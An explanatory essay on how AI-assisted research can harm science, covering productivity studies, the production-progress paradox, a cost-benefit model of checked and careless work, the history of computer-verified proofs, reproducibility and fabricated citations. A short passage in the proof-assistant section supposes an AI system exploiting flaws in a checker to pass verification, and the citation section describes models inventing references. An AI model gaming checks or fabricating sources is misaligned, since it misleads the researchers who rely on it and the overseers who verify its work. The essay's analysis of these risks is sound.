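# When AI-assisted research harms science: unsound methods, unchecked results, ethical lapses and the norms that guard against them

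## How more research output can mean less science

AI-assisted research is research in which an AI system does part of the intellectual work, such as searching the literature, writing code, analysing data, proving a theorem or drafting the paper. Most of these systems are large language models, programs trained on huge collections of text to write prose or code on request. A research agent carries out many steps by itself, running code, reading the results and choosing the next step. Both have made papers much less work to produce. But a paper is only a means to knowledge, and an incorrect one can take up more of other people's time than its author saved by using AI.

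Scientists adopted AI tools quickly. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a Google-led study, surveyed more than 600 scientists. Nearly half used AI every day, and they reported saving almost 7 hours a week on average, most of which went back into research. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, classified over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. Data analysis is more prominent in Claude use. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

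All three companies sell the tools they studied, and the time savings are the users' own estimates. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a report for the newspaper China Science Daily, cites Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, who distrusts such estimates because people, and AI enthusiasts especially, judge their own productivity badly. According to the same report, OpenAI also surveyed 251 of the scientists, and about 45% said that having to spend time checking or correcting the model's answers limited its value.

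Agents now run physical experiments too. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026), one model acted as principal investigator, another ran computations on a supercomputer and a third operated the instrument. Human researchers had assembled the apparatus and set limits on voltage and power. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes similar work at a synchrotron, a large X-ray source, where the teams kept complete transcripts so that readers can trace decisions to the people and agents who made them.

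### How scientists check each other

Peer review is the best-known check. A journal editor sends a manuscript to a few specialists, the referees, who look for faults and advise on whether to publish. Many authors also post a preprint, a version that no referee has yet seen. Two other checks are more thorough. A result is reproducible if someone else can run the same analysis on the same data and get the same answer. It replicates if someone repeats the study with new data and finds the same thing. A reproducible result can still be wrong, for instance because the original sample was unrepresentative, and only a replication would show it.

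Referees read the paper, but in computational work most of the science is in the code, which they seldom open and often could not get. In one survey of 1,800 biomedical papers whose authors had promised to share their data and code, 93% did not share them.

AI can do some of this checking, but someone has to be able to check its work. In autumn 2026 an anonymous author had two AI agents redo the analyses of the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, with a third to verify the results, and announced that the work had a number of problems. Kelkar (2026), in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI*, points out that the author released neither data nor code for the audit, so neither readers nor the two economists could test the accusation.

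### Kapoor and Narayanan's argument

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Blekhman disputes this and several similar forecasts in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. *Could AI slow science?*, published in July 2025 by two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor, is the best-known case against such forecasts. They note that the rate at which scientists publish papers grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, yet progress was constant or slowing on the available measures. They call this the production-progress paradox. By progress they mean breakthroughs in understanding, and their example is plate tectonics. No number of papers on how a cooling Earth might wrinkle into mountains would have added up to the discovery that continents move.

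They offer five lines of evidence:

- Papers that displace earlier work, judging by who cites what, make up a shrinking share of the total.
- The number of distinct phrases in paper titles, a rough sign of new ideas, stopped growing in the early 2000s.
- Scientists who compared Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s rated the early ones about as important as the late ones, although the late ones came out of a far larger and richer enterprise.
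- Of the discoveries that won a Nobel Prize in 1970, 90% had appeared in the previous twenty years. By 2015 the figure was 50%.
- Economists found that output per researcher was falling in semiconductors, agriculture and medicine alike.

None of these trends is solid evidence on its own. Changes in citation habits could produce the first, and AlphaFold, the protein-structure model that earned a Nobel Prize, does not count as disruptive by that measure. A longer wait for the prize may only mean that committees now take longer to recognize discoveries. Narayanan and Kapoor concede much of this. They are confident that progress has slowed relative to the number of papers and the people and money involved, but much less sure that total progress has slowed. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) note in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* that even the relative decline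 is disputed, with some critics blaming the measurements.

Whether AI widens or narrows the gap between research output and scientific progress depends on what caused it. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect overproduction. Scientists can read only so many papers a year, so as more are published, they fall back on work that is already famous and overlook new ideas. Hiring committees count papers, so researchers choose safe topics that will yield them. If they are right, making papers easier to produce will make the problem worse, like adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at the toll booth. A rival explanation is that each generation has more to learn before it can contribute. In that case, AI could narrow the gap by making the existing literature easier to search and letting small teams do work that used to require large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the cause is not settled,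 which is probably the weakest part of the argument.

Their other worries hold whatever the cause. Using an AI tool takes less skill than noticing its errors. They have collected more than 600 faulty machine-learning papers from 30 fields, many of them spoiled because test data leaked into training. Accurate predictions can also sustain a bad theory. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' movements very well by adding small circles to their model wherever the fit was poor. And researchers can get a solution without the understanding that normally comes from finding it. The mathematician William Thurston proved the main theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, so quickly and tersely that graduate students left the field, although many good questions remained.

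One early commenter objected that the essay answers forecasts about future AI with evidence about the language models of July 2025. That objection has become stronger with time. According to Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, mathematicians were organizing a joint project by November 2026 on the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a central statement about prime numbers. They had a computer-verified proof that no human yet understood, and they wanted to extract one that people could read. The systems of 2025 could not have produced such a proof. The case is also a clear example of a problem being solved before anyone understands the solution.

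The main reply to this argument is that these faults are older than AI. Bresnahan (2026), in *LLMs and the work of science*, observes that paper counts and journal prestige were poor proxies for scientific contribution long before language models, and that he can infer very little about a study's quality from a model's involvement. Zhao Bin of Fudan University goes further in a blog post that 虎嗅网 republished as *AI在科学出版中并非更慢更差更贵* (2026). He blames publish-or-perish evaluation and accuses critics of counting the extra work for editors while ignoring the labour that AI saves elsewhere, such as in drug development. On this view, universities and funders should change what they reward, not restrict the tools.

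In *Response to ASAP Request for Information*, a letter to two US senators, Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) wrote that the gap between research output and scientific progress opened before AI spread and came from incentives that favour quantity. They asked the government to stop pushing AI adoption and to pay for quality control, but did not ask for restrictions. Incentives have proved hard to reform. Scientists have complained about the pressure to publish for decades, but every attempt to change it has failed, and researchers soon learn to game whatever new measure replaces the old one. Hiring decisions can't be based on actual progress because it becomes clear only years later.

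### Who gains and who pays

Economists distinguish between the private and social returns on a piece of research. The private return is what the author gains minus what the author puts in, and the social return is what everyone gains minus what everyone puts in. The author of a paper gains a line on a CV and perhaps a job, while referees and readers supply most of the time and money that others spend checking whether the result is right. When writing a paper took months, the two returns stayed roughly in step because few people would spend that long on something worthless. AI removes this constraint by making papers quick to write.

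*AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* reports that scientists who use AI write more papers, collect more citations and advance faster in their careers. These are correlations, though, and ambitious people may adopt new tools sooner. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) makes the more severe argument that once evaluators reward the outward signs of quality and no longer track the truth closely, honest effort no longer benefits the individual who makes it.

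A simple account makes the difference visible. Let the net effect of a piece of research be

net effect = pV − (1 − p)(1 − d)H − C − K

where p is the chance that the result is right, V its value if it is right, H the harm if it is wrong and people rely on it, d the chance that checking catches an error, C the cost to the author and K the checking cost to everyone else. The first term is the expected gain in knowledge. The second is the expected harm from errors that slip through, since a result does damage only if it is wrong and nobody notices. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, uses almost the same expression for a reader who decides whether to check a paper. His version has no C, because the reader does not bear it.

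The numbers below are illustrative, not measurements. V and H are both 100, and checking catches half of all errors.

| Case | p | C | K | Expected value | Expected harm | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work without AI | 0.8 | 30 | 10 | 80 | 10 | +30 |
| Careless AI work | 0.3 | 2 | 20 | 30 | 35 | −27 |
| AI work that its authors checked | 0.8 | 10 | 10 | 80 | 10 | +50 |

Compared with ordinary work, the careless paper saves its author 28 units. But its expected value is 50 lower, its expected harm is 25 higher, and it adds 10 to the burden on referees and readers, because faults in fluent text take longer to find. If the writing took no effort, the saving would grow by only 2. The careless paper breaks even only if its chance of being right is at least 0.48.

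The checked paper does better than both. Its authors spend 8 more than the careless ones, and the world gains 77 in return. Many scientists already make a similar extra effort. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites a result from the Google survey that 46% of the scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the saving on checking its output.

Suppose that a publication is worth 40 to its author and that a journal rejects any paper in which it catches an error. After subtracting the author's effort, an ordinary paper then brings the author an expected 6, a careless one 24 and a checked one 26. The checked paper is slightly better for the author than the careless one, but authors have more topics than time. The effort that goes into one ordinary paper, 30 units, is enough for three checked papers or fifteen careless ones. The fifteen careless papers bring their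 author 360, compared with 78 for the three checked ones, but they do the world 405 in harm, whereas the checked papers give it 150 in benefit.

An effective ban on AI would push the author's cost back up to 30. It would stop the careless paper and the checked one alike, and so lose the best case in the table. Charging authors for the checking would work better. If each author paid K, they would gain 4 from the careless paper and 16 from the checked one, which would also return more per unit spent. Achim's more rigorous economic analysis has a related result: in a market where researchers pay for the reviewers' time they use, cheaper research production raises the total surplus. But an author working without AI would now lose 4 on an ordinary paper, and in practice a researcher without grant money may not be able to pay at all.

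The balance also varies greatly between fields. If a program can check a result almost perfectly and with little effort, as proof assistants do for mathematical proofs written in a formal language, even a method that is usually wrong can be worth using. With d at 1 and K at 2, the careless case comes out at +26. If nobody relies on the result because its author offers it as a hunch, H is zero and the case comes out at +8. Carelessness does harm where errors are hard to find and other people build on the result, as in medicine.

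### Crowding, trust and skill

Manuscripts compete with one another for the same referees, but in the formula each paper is independent, with a fixed K and a fixed d. *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?* (Jones, 2026) reports that Elsevier, one of the largest publishers, received 3.5 million submissions in 2024 and more than 4.2 million in 2025, and that arXiv, the largest preprint server, has capped how many papers one person may submit.

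In Kuhle's model, readers check a paper only if the expected value of a right result and the expected damage from a wrong one both exceed the value of the time the check takes. Suppose a right result is worth 100, a wrong one does 100 in damage, and the time is worth 20. Readers then ignore authors whose papers have less than a 20% chance of being right, check those between 20% and 80%, and trust the rest on reputation. If more papers compete for the same hours and the time becomes worth 40, they check only those between 40% and 60%. At 50 they check nobody, so they ignore unknown authors and trust famous ones unchecked. This reverses if AI reduces the effort of checking proportionally faster than the effort of writing, which is why *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) calls for research that is designed to be easier to verify.

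In Achim's model, an editor cannot observe quality directly and relies on signs such as the scope of a project, which used to be hard to fake. When producing papers becomes easy enough, weaker researchers can imitate stronger ones, and referees spend more of their time on weak work. Referees then find reviewing less worthwhile and may do less of it. Beyond a certain point, the amount of verified knowledge stops growing and can fall, even if the editor does everything right. This would not happen if the editor could see quality directly. Achim calls the effect on society's total surplus ambiguous, because research also takes fewer resources to do. Both models are theoretical and show only how a loss could occur, without evidence on whether one has.

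Trust in research also falls when readers cannot tell careful work from careless work. Castellacci and colleagues compare this to the used car market, where buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones offer less for all of them. A hiring committee that cannot separate an applicant's contribution from the model's learns less from a publication list, which hurts careful applicants as well as careless ones.

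AI's effects on skill take longer to appear. *Charting a Course for AI in Science* (Aiken, Batalis and Tananbaum, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools in their work but only 27% felt adequately trained to use them. People also learn to do research by doing the tedious parts, which are the parts AI takes over. The evidence suggests that how people use AI matters most. Castellacci and colleagues describe two experiments on learning to program in which access to a language model made no difference to the average result. But students who had it write solutions covered more material and understood less, while those who asked it for explanations understood more. A generation of researchers who learned the first way would be worse at both producing right results and catching wrong ones, which would lower p and d for every later project.

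The formula omits some of AI's benefits. AI helps people who write in a second language, and it can reduce the work of checking results. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week trial in which 35 laboratories let 936 agents write studies and review one another. Before the studies appeared, 20 of the 62 agents at the laboratory where the trial began publicly corrected their own claims, issuing 32 corrections in total. Torres adds that blinded raters scored the agents' studies above recent human preprints for rigour and below them for novelty and significance. In the formula, that looks like a higher p with a lower V. It also counts against assuming that AI work is inherently careless, although most of these agents studied small language models, where running the code settles most disputes.

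### A project, a practice and AI as a whole

Arguments about AI in science often confuse separate questions, including whether a single project does harm and whether a practice does. To judge a single project, it is nearly enough to ask how likely the result is to be right, who will rely on it and who will check it. A practice can be harmful even when most instances of it look harmless. For example, one draft that no author has read closely may turn out to be correct and take up only one referee's afternoon, but if submitting such drafts becomes a general habit, they crowd out other people's papers. Data leakage is likewise a fault in a way of testing models, so criticizing it doesn't discredit researchers who test them properly.

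Whether AI as a whole harms science is a much larger question, because answering it requires a comparison with the science that would have happened without AI. A few results also have far larger effects than the rest. On the figures above, one discovery with a net effect of 2,700 would cancel the damage from a hundred careless papers. A list of retractions therefore cannot show that AI is bad for science, nor can a celebrated proof show that unchecked manuscripts are harmless. Large-scale data can reduce the uncertainty, and so far they point to gains for individual researchers and a narrower range of topics.

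Castellacci and colleagues describe a workshop in Lucca in April 2026 where economists and innovation scholars debated a motion that the benefits of generative AI in research outweigh its risks and that academia's existing self-regulation can manage those risks. The vote was ten to six in favor before the debate and nine to eight after it. The group was tiny and unrepresentative, but those who changed their minds still believed in the benefits and no longer thought self-regulation was enough.

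## The rules for trusting computer results that existed before AI

Established research practice is the set of written and unwritten rules a field uses to keep its results checkable, honest and attributable. Many of the rules that now apply to AI are decades old, because researchers already had to decide when to believe a computer. Mathematicians argued about this openly. A proof is supposed to be something a reader can check, and from 1976 onward some important proofs were too long for any reader to check.

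### The four-colour theorem

Four colours are enough to colour any map so that countries with a shared border always differ. Francis Guthrie conjectured this in 1852, and Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879. Percy Heawood pointed out eleven years later that the proof was wrong, so being short enough to read didn't guarantee that a proof was correct either.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. Then they compiled a list of almost 1,500 arrangements of neighbouring countries and showed that the smallest such map must contain at least one of them. They also showed that it cannot contain any of them, because a map with any of these arrangements can be shrunk, and a four-colouring of the smaller map can be turned into one of the original. They worked out the first step by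 hand, in about 10,000 cases, and used some 1,200 hours of computer time on the second.

Gonthier recounts in *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem* that some critics disliked the style of the original computer-assisted proof because they had hoped for an elegant argument that would explain why the theorem is true. Others worried, more practically, that programs often contain errors and are hard to relate precisely to a mathematical statement. In *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, the graph theorist Robin Thomas also complains that, as far as he knew, nobody had independently verified all of the portion done by people, which ran to 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 more pages with almost 2,500 diagrams, and 400 pages of microfiche. The most thorough attempt was a master's thesis that got through about 40% of the first part.

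Thomas and three colleagues tried to check the proof, soon gave up, and wrote a new one along the same lines. It needed 633 arrangements, and it used 32 rules for the part Appel and Haken had analyzed by hand with 487. Thomas and his colleagues did this part by computer too, because they trusted a program more than a tired person to work through thousands of cases. They put their programs and documentation online. The programs used only whole numbers, which avoids rounding errors. Where their method overlapped with earlier work, readers could compare intermediate figures. One of Thomas's students rewrote half of the computation in a different programming language, another student verified the other half, and a third student, elsewhere, wrote separate programs for both halves.

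Thomas conceded that readers still had to take the compiler and the hardware on faith. But he thought the same fault was far less likely to occur on every computer than a person was to make a mistake while checking the same number of cases. According to Gonthier, the new proof and a definitive monograph on the old one removed most of the doubt.

### A search that expected hardware errors

A projective plane of order 10 would have 111 points and 111 lines, with 11 points on every line. Any two lines would meet in exactly one point, and any two points would lie on exactly one line. Such planes exist whenever the order is a prime or a power of a prime. A 1949 theorem rules out order 6, so order 10 was the smallest open case. Clement Lam and his colleagues searched for a plane of order 10 by computer and reported in 1989 that none exists.

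If the search had found a projective plane, anyone could have checked it in minutes. It found none, and that result depends on the whole search being correct, because a single missed branch could have contained a plane. In *Is This Really the End?*, Lam said that his search probably had faults. The supercomputer reportedly flipped a random bit of memory about once in a thousand hours, so he expected two or three errors. A colleague had discovered one by chance after a breakdown, when a rerun of 1,000 cases produced different statistics. Lam called the outcome "only an experimental result" and asked for independent verification.

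He also explained why the errors probably did not matter. The search had about half a million starting points. If only one of them led to a plane, the chance that one of three random errors affected it would be about 6 in a million. A real plane would also contain 24,675 of the patterns from which the search started. These were unlikely to all be equivalent, so the program would have had more than one chance to find the plane.

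This is a good argument about random faults, but a programming mistake can remove the same branch every time. Bright, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *A SAT-based Resolution of Lam's Problem*, redid the hardest part of the search and counted a different number of starting points from both Lam and an independent check from 2011, which also disagreed with each other. In an easier part of the problem, Bright, Cheung and colleagues (2019), in *A Nonexistence Certificate for Projective Planes of Order Ten*, had already found partial planes that earlier programs missed because of bugs. Bright (2026), in *Can We Trust the Machine?*, shows a 51-column partial plane that the 2011 check had supposedly ruled out. Every search found that there is no complete plane, but two independent programs had both been wrong about details.

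Bright's group therefore translated the problem into a long list of conditions on true-or-false variables and gave it to a SAT solver, a general-purpose program that determines whether all the conditions can hold at once. If they cannot, the solver writes a log of deductions that ends in a contradiction, and a much simpler program can check the log. For the order-10 plane, the log takes up 110 tebibytes, and checking it took 3.8 years of computing. Readers no longer have to trust the search program, but they still have to trust the translation into logic and some older theorems that no computer has checked.

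### The Kepler conjecture

Johannes Kepler asserted in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the grocer's pyramid of oranges, which fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74%. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998, with 300 pages of text and about 40,000 lines of code.

The *Annals of Mathematics* gave Hales's computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture to twelve referees, who ran a long seminar on it. Every detail they checked was correct, though some took weeks to check. They eventually stopped. *Formal Proof*, by Hales, quotes the editor's letter, which explained that the referees could not certify the proof and never would, because they had "run out of energy to devote to the problem". To Hales's knowledge, they never examined the code carefully. The full proof appeared in 2006 without complete certification. The journal also adopted a policy for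 computer-assisted proofs under which referees check the human part as usual but may look only at the authors' precautions against errors in the computer part.

Hales and Ferguson's proof of the Kepler conjecture depends on about a thousand inequalities, and ordinary computer arithmetic rounds numbers, which could make a false inequality look true. They therefore used interval arithmetic, in which the computer stores a lower and an upper bound for every quantity and always rounds outward. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the method with a proof that x − arctan(x) is positive for every x from 1 to 2. Plugging in the whole interval gives bounds of −0.11 and 1.22, which is inconclusive. But at the midpoint the value is between 0.517 and 0.518, and the derivatives show that it can change by at most 0.409 on either side. The function therefore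 stays between 0.108 and 0.927, which proves the claim. Hales and Ferguson also wrote separate programs, in C and C++, and compared the results to find bugs.

Hales wanted more certainty than this, so in 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to have a computer check every step of the proof, in both the text and the code.

### How a proof assistant works

Harrison (2008) defines a formal proof as one written in a precise artificial language that permits only a fixed set of steps. A proof assistant is a program that checks such proofs and helps people write them. Flyspeck mostly used one called HOL Light.

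The user begins with the statement, and must define every term in it. Flyspeck represents each ball, of radius 1, by its centre, so a packing V is a set of points at least 2 apart. The formal Kepler conjecture is then that for every packing V there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1,

number of points of V within distance r of the origin ≤ πr³/√18 + cr²

A container of radius r has r³ times the volume of one ball, so the first term is the number of balls that fit at 74% density. The second term accounts for balls at the edge of the container and becomes small relative to the first as r grows.

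The user then writes a script that builds the proof. Only a small core program, the kernel, can turn the script into a theorem, because the programming language treats theorems as a special kind of object that nothing else can create. HOL Light's kernel has three axioms and ten rules of inference. One rule, for example, takes the theorems a = b and b = c and produces the theorem a = c. Anyone can add procedures that search for proofs or fill in routine steps. A faulty procedure may not find a proof, but it can't create a false theorem. Flyspeck's half a million lines of script are checked by a kernel of fewer than 500 lines.

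It follows that the program that finds an answer can be much less reliable than the one that checks it. Part of the Kepler proof consists of showing that certain systems of inequalities have no solution. One example from Hales and colleagues includes the conditions

x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15,  x + y ≤ 6,  x ≥ 5,  y ≥ 0

Multiplying the first inequality by 0.704 and adding the second gives 1.704x + 0.00032y ≤ 8.2176. But x is at least 5 and y is not negative, so the left side is at least 8.52, which is a contradiction. An ordinary optimization program finds multipliers like 0.704, and another program adjusts them because they may be imprecise. The proof assistant only has to multiply and add, which it did for 43,078 such systems.

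Users of a proof assistant still have to trust its kernel. Hales estimated in 2008 that commercial software ships with about one bug per hundred lines, while users of the leading proof assistants had found three to five bugs in each over 15 to 20 years. He knew of only one proof that had to be retracted because of such a bug, in a system he did not count among the best. The compiler and the processor could also be faulty. Running the proof in a second, independently written assistant guards against faults in all three. If each of n systems wrongly accepts a proof with probability p, and they fail independently, the chance that all n accept it is pⁿ.

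No number of proof assistants can check whether a formal statement means what people think it does, a problem known as statement fidelity. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) illustrates this with Fermat's last theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in natural numbers when n is greater than 2. If the formal definition of a natural number includes zero, the theorem is false, since 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ, and a proof assistant will certify the disproof. Someone who knows the subject therefore has to read the statement and the definitions, but this is manageable. When Gonthier checked the four-colour theorem in the proof assistant Coq, a reader needed to understand only about 230 of the script's roughly 60,000 lines.

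Flyspeck finished in 2014, after an estimated 20 work-years. The team corrected hundreds of small errors in the original text and a more serious one in its most difficult part. They also found a bug in an old program, which by luck had not affected the 1998 result. A second computing centre repeated the longest calculation and got identical results.

The team itself reported the check's limits. Hales had rewritten the proof to make it easier to formalize, so nobody has shown that the 1998 version is free of errors. One part was done in a different proof assistant, and its statement was translated into HOL Light by hand. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, calls this translation the weakest link in the project. Formal proofs written by AI have the same weak point and some new ones.

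### Reproducible research

Klowden and Tao observe that mathematicians came to accept large computations once authors shared their code, separated computed claims from the rest of the argument, and provided extra data for sanity checks. They think this moved mathematics closer to the natural sciences, where a well-designed experiment also counts as evidence. But scientists who relied on computation did not meet that standard very well.

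Jon Claerbout, a geophysicist at Stanford, noticed in the 1980s that members of his laboratory struggled to reproduce their own computations a few months after finishing a paper. He had them organize their files so that a short command would rebuild each figure from the data. His Stanford colleague David Donoho took up the idea in statistics. In 1995 he and Jonathan Buckheit wrote that a paper in computational science is only an advertisement for the scholarship, which is the software and instructions that produced the figures.

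Journal rules that require authors to share data and code have little effect if nobody enforces them. Victoria Stodden, a statistician with legal training who had earlier worked on licences for reusing code, tested one such rule with two colleagues. They requested the data and code behind 204 papers published in *Science* after the journal began requiring authors to share them. They obtained material for 44% of the papers and estimated that they could reproduce the findings of 26%.

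Shared code is not always enough to repeat a result. Many programs use random numbers, such as to choose a model's starting values, and give a different answer each time unless the researcher fixes the seed, the number from which the random sequence starts. A fixed seed makes a run repeatable, but it can make a lucky run look typical. In 2018, Peter Henderson and colleagues ran a learning algorithm ten times, changing only the seed. When they averaged the runs in two groups of five, the results looked as if they came from two different algorithms. Careful researchers therefore fix their seeds and report how much the results vary across many seeds.

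Rerunning a program also reproduces its bugs. In the early 1990s Les Hatton gave the same input to nine commercial packages for processing seismic data, which different companies had written to do the same calculations. The results should have agreed to about six significant figures, but by the end of the processing they agreed to only one or two. Rerunning any one package would have given the same answer each time, so it would not have exposed the problem. The remedy is to write a second program independently, although the order-10 plane is a reminder that two programs can both be wrong. It also helps to test a program on cases with known answers, as engineers do when they simulate a flow that has an exact solution before one that doesn't.

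Scientists also report uncertainty estimates, which others can test later. In 1986, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff tested the estimates reported for historical measurements of physical constants, including the speed of light, and found that physicists had often been overconfident. An error bar in science, unlike the bounds in the Kepler proof, depends on assumptions that may be wrong.

### Preregistration

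Rerunning a published analysis does not reveal whether the researchers tried many others and reported only the one that worked. By convention, a result is statistically significant if data at least as striking would turn up less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. Someone who runs 20 independent tests on pure noise therefore has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one significant result. Readers who see only that result cannot tell that the other tests were run.

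In preregistration, researchers write down their hypothesis and their plans for collecting and analysing the data before they see the results, and deposit a dated copy in a public registry. Medicine adopted the practice first, for clinical trials. It spread through psychology after the replication crisis, when many well-known findings could not be replicated. In the best-known test, published in 2015, a large collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies. Significant results were reported in 97% of the original studies and 36% of the replications.

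Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large heart-disease trials funded by one US institute before and after 2000, when registration became standard. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Other things also changed over those years, such as the quality of the comparison groups' treatment, so registration may not explain all of the drop. Researchers who preregister a study can still explore the data, but readers can tell which findings were predicted and which came from exploring.

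### How well the rules fit AI

Mathematicians and computational scientists arrived at similar rules. Someone named on the paper is responsible for the result, including the part a machine did. The paper must report the method in full, with any known faults, as Lam did with his computer's memory errors. Other people must be able to repeat the work. The more a tool can do that a person cannot follow, the stronger the checks must be, which is why spot checks by twelve referees did not settle the Kepler conjecture.

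These rules were developed for conventional programs. An expert can read such a program line by line, and with the same input and seed it will normally do the same thing again. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, and reading them does not reveal how it will answer. It usually picks its words partly at random. Even with that randomness switched off, a commercial service may give different answers to the same question, because rounding errors depend on which other requests the computer is handling at the same time. In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one question to a model 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the arithmetic, all 1,000 answers were identical. Researchers who run a model themselves can therefore make it repeatable, but those who use a company's service usually can't, and the company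 may withdraw the model before anyone tries to repeat the study.

The contrast between conventional programs and language models is less sharp than it looks. Hardly anyone read the code for the Kepler proof, and Lam's computer did not do exactly the same thing each time. Confidence in both results eventually came from checking the output with something simpler. If a language model suggests a proof and a proof assistant accepts it, the model's inner workings matter no more than those of the program that found the multiplier 0.704. If a model writes code for an analysis, that code is a conventional program that researchers can read, test and publish.

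The old rules fit worst where the model's judgements are the data, for example when it sorts 10,000 interview answers by topic, because there is no certificate to check. The best precedent is probably how researchers treat a measuring instrument. They can test the model on answers that people have already sorted, report how often it errs, keep everything it produced, and test again whenever the model changes.

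Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than agreement between proof assistants. Lam's estimate and Hales's pⁿ both assume that errors are independent, but language models learn from much of the same text and may share mistakes. If three models are each wrong 10% of the time, all three will be wrong in 0.1% of cases if their errors are independent, but in at least 5% if half of each model's errors are common to all three.

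Klowden and Tao describe how mathematicians judge an argument by its "smell" before they check the details, because people who make deep mistakes tend to make superficial ones as well. Referees can't rely on this shortcut with AI-written mathematics, which can look flawless and still contain an elementary blunder. According to Hales and colleagues, Mark Adams, who audited Flyspeck, advised auditors to assume malicious intent even when checking human work, since someone might exploit a flaw in the proof assistant to finish on time. There is more reason for this precaution with an AI system whose training rewarded it for passing checks.

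## Searching the literature and giving credit

Researchers usually begin by finding out what is already known, and they cite what they find. A citation directs the reader to the evidence for a claim and credits whoever produced it. AI has made the search much faster, but it has also added nonexistent papers to some reference lists and led people to announce decades-old results as new.

### Why language models invent references

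A language model without a search tool writes a reference the way it writes other text, by choosing one likely word after another. For a famous paper the likely words are usually correct, because the training text contained them many times. For an obscure paper the model may have learned only what references in that field tend to look like, so it produces a plausible title, authors and journal. According to *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), later training on people's ratings can make this worse, because it penalizes "I don't know" and rewards confident answers.

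Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of their references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten commercial models and found fabricated references only when prompts asked for citations. In 3,030 answers to other prompts, the models gave no formal citations. Keeping only the references that three or more models gave raised accuracy from 16.5% to 95.6%. Models seldom invent the same paper, so their agreement is better evidence that a reference is real than that a line of reasoning is sound. This filter probably also favours famous papers, which every model can cite.

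A search tool first retrieves papers from an index, and the model then writes its answer from them. Aaron Tay, head of data services at Singapore Management University's library, tested 100 references from such tools and found that the tools almost never invent one, because ordinary code checks each reference against the index. In a small medical comparison, *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, all 47 references from OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, were real, while the chatbot DeepSeek made up 13 of its 39.

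A literature index may itself be wrong. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found a Google Scholar entry for a nonexistent paper on attacking language models. Published work had cited it. A tool that relies on such an index will return the false entry as a real paper.

The other fault is citing a real paper for a claim it does not support. Tay calls this citation unfaithfulness in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*. Search tools look for papers on the same topic as the claim, but a paper on the right topic may not support the claim. A study showing that a drug shrinks tumours in mice closely matches a claim about the drug in patients, but is not evidence for it. Zhao and colleagues consider this fault more common than invented references and much harder to detect, because automatic detection requires interpreting both the claim and the cited paper.

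### How common fabricated references are

The largest audit, by Zhao and colleagues, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They looked up every title in large databases. Some real works can't be found this way, so they took the failure rate before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv (biology), 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN (social science and law). They estimate that the four collections gained about 147,000 fabricated references in 2025, assuming the trend continued through the end of the year. Most of the affected papers contained only a few.

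Maxim Topaz of Columbia University began a second audit after a journal editor queried a reference in one of his own commentaries and it turned out to be false. He told the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily that he had used a chatbot to polish the commentary, and that it had added the false reference, which he missed even though he had checked them all. His team's results appeared in *The Lancet* in May 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that the team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The team put the precision of its method at 91%, so about one flagged reference in eleven was probably a false alarm.

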